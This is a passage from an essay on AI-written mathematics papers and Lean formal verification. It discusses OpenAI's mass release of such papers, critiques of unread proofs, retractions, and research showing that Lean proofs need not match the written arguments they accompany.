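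The terms favour Thomas in one odd way, because Max wins nothing if nobody finds the flaw in a false proof before the year is up.

The bet runs until September 2027. The Collatz disproof came too early to count, and comparator would reject Trail of Bits' proof because of its extra axiom. No later false proof is known to have met the terms.

### Proofs that nobody has read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem after people have read, criticised and generalised it and absorbed it into their work. Human attention is limited, so large numbers of unread papers make it harder to pick out the ones that matter.

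One of their objections is that the checker also has to be checked, which leads to a regress. This does happen in Lean, where the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. But human readers also make mistakes, and people still find a second reader useful.

OpenAI's papers provide a small test of whether Lean helps. Xena reports that OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that it does. About 40% of the papers had Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five. The three retracted papers also shared an error, so they barely count as separate cases.

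Even when a paper does come with Lean code, the check may not apply to the paper's argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding any proof that Lean accepts for a correct Lean statement of a theorem and faithfully translating every definition and step of a written proof. An AI system that finds a proof may have changed the argument along the way, so its success does not show that the written proof is right. The paper reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

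They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer program can solve in every case. A particular paper may still be easy to translate. A mismatch between a paper and its Lean proof does not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, just as the differences Asher found do not cast doubt on Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Bastounis and colleagues show that a successful Lean check is no substitute for refereeing the accompanying paper.

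Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts the checks but does not think they replace understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He does not consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each result, so he could easily spend longer studying a proof than the model spent finding it.
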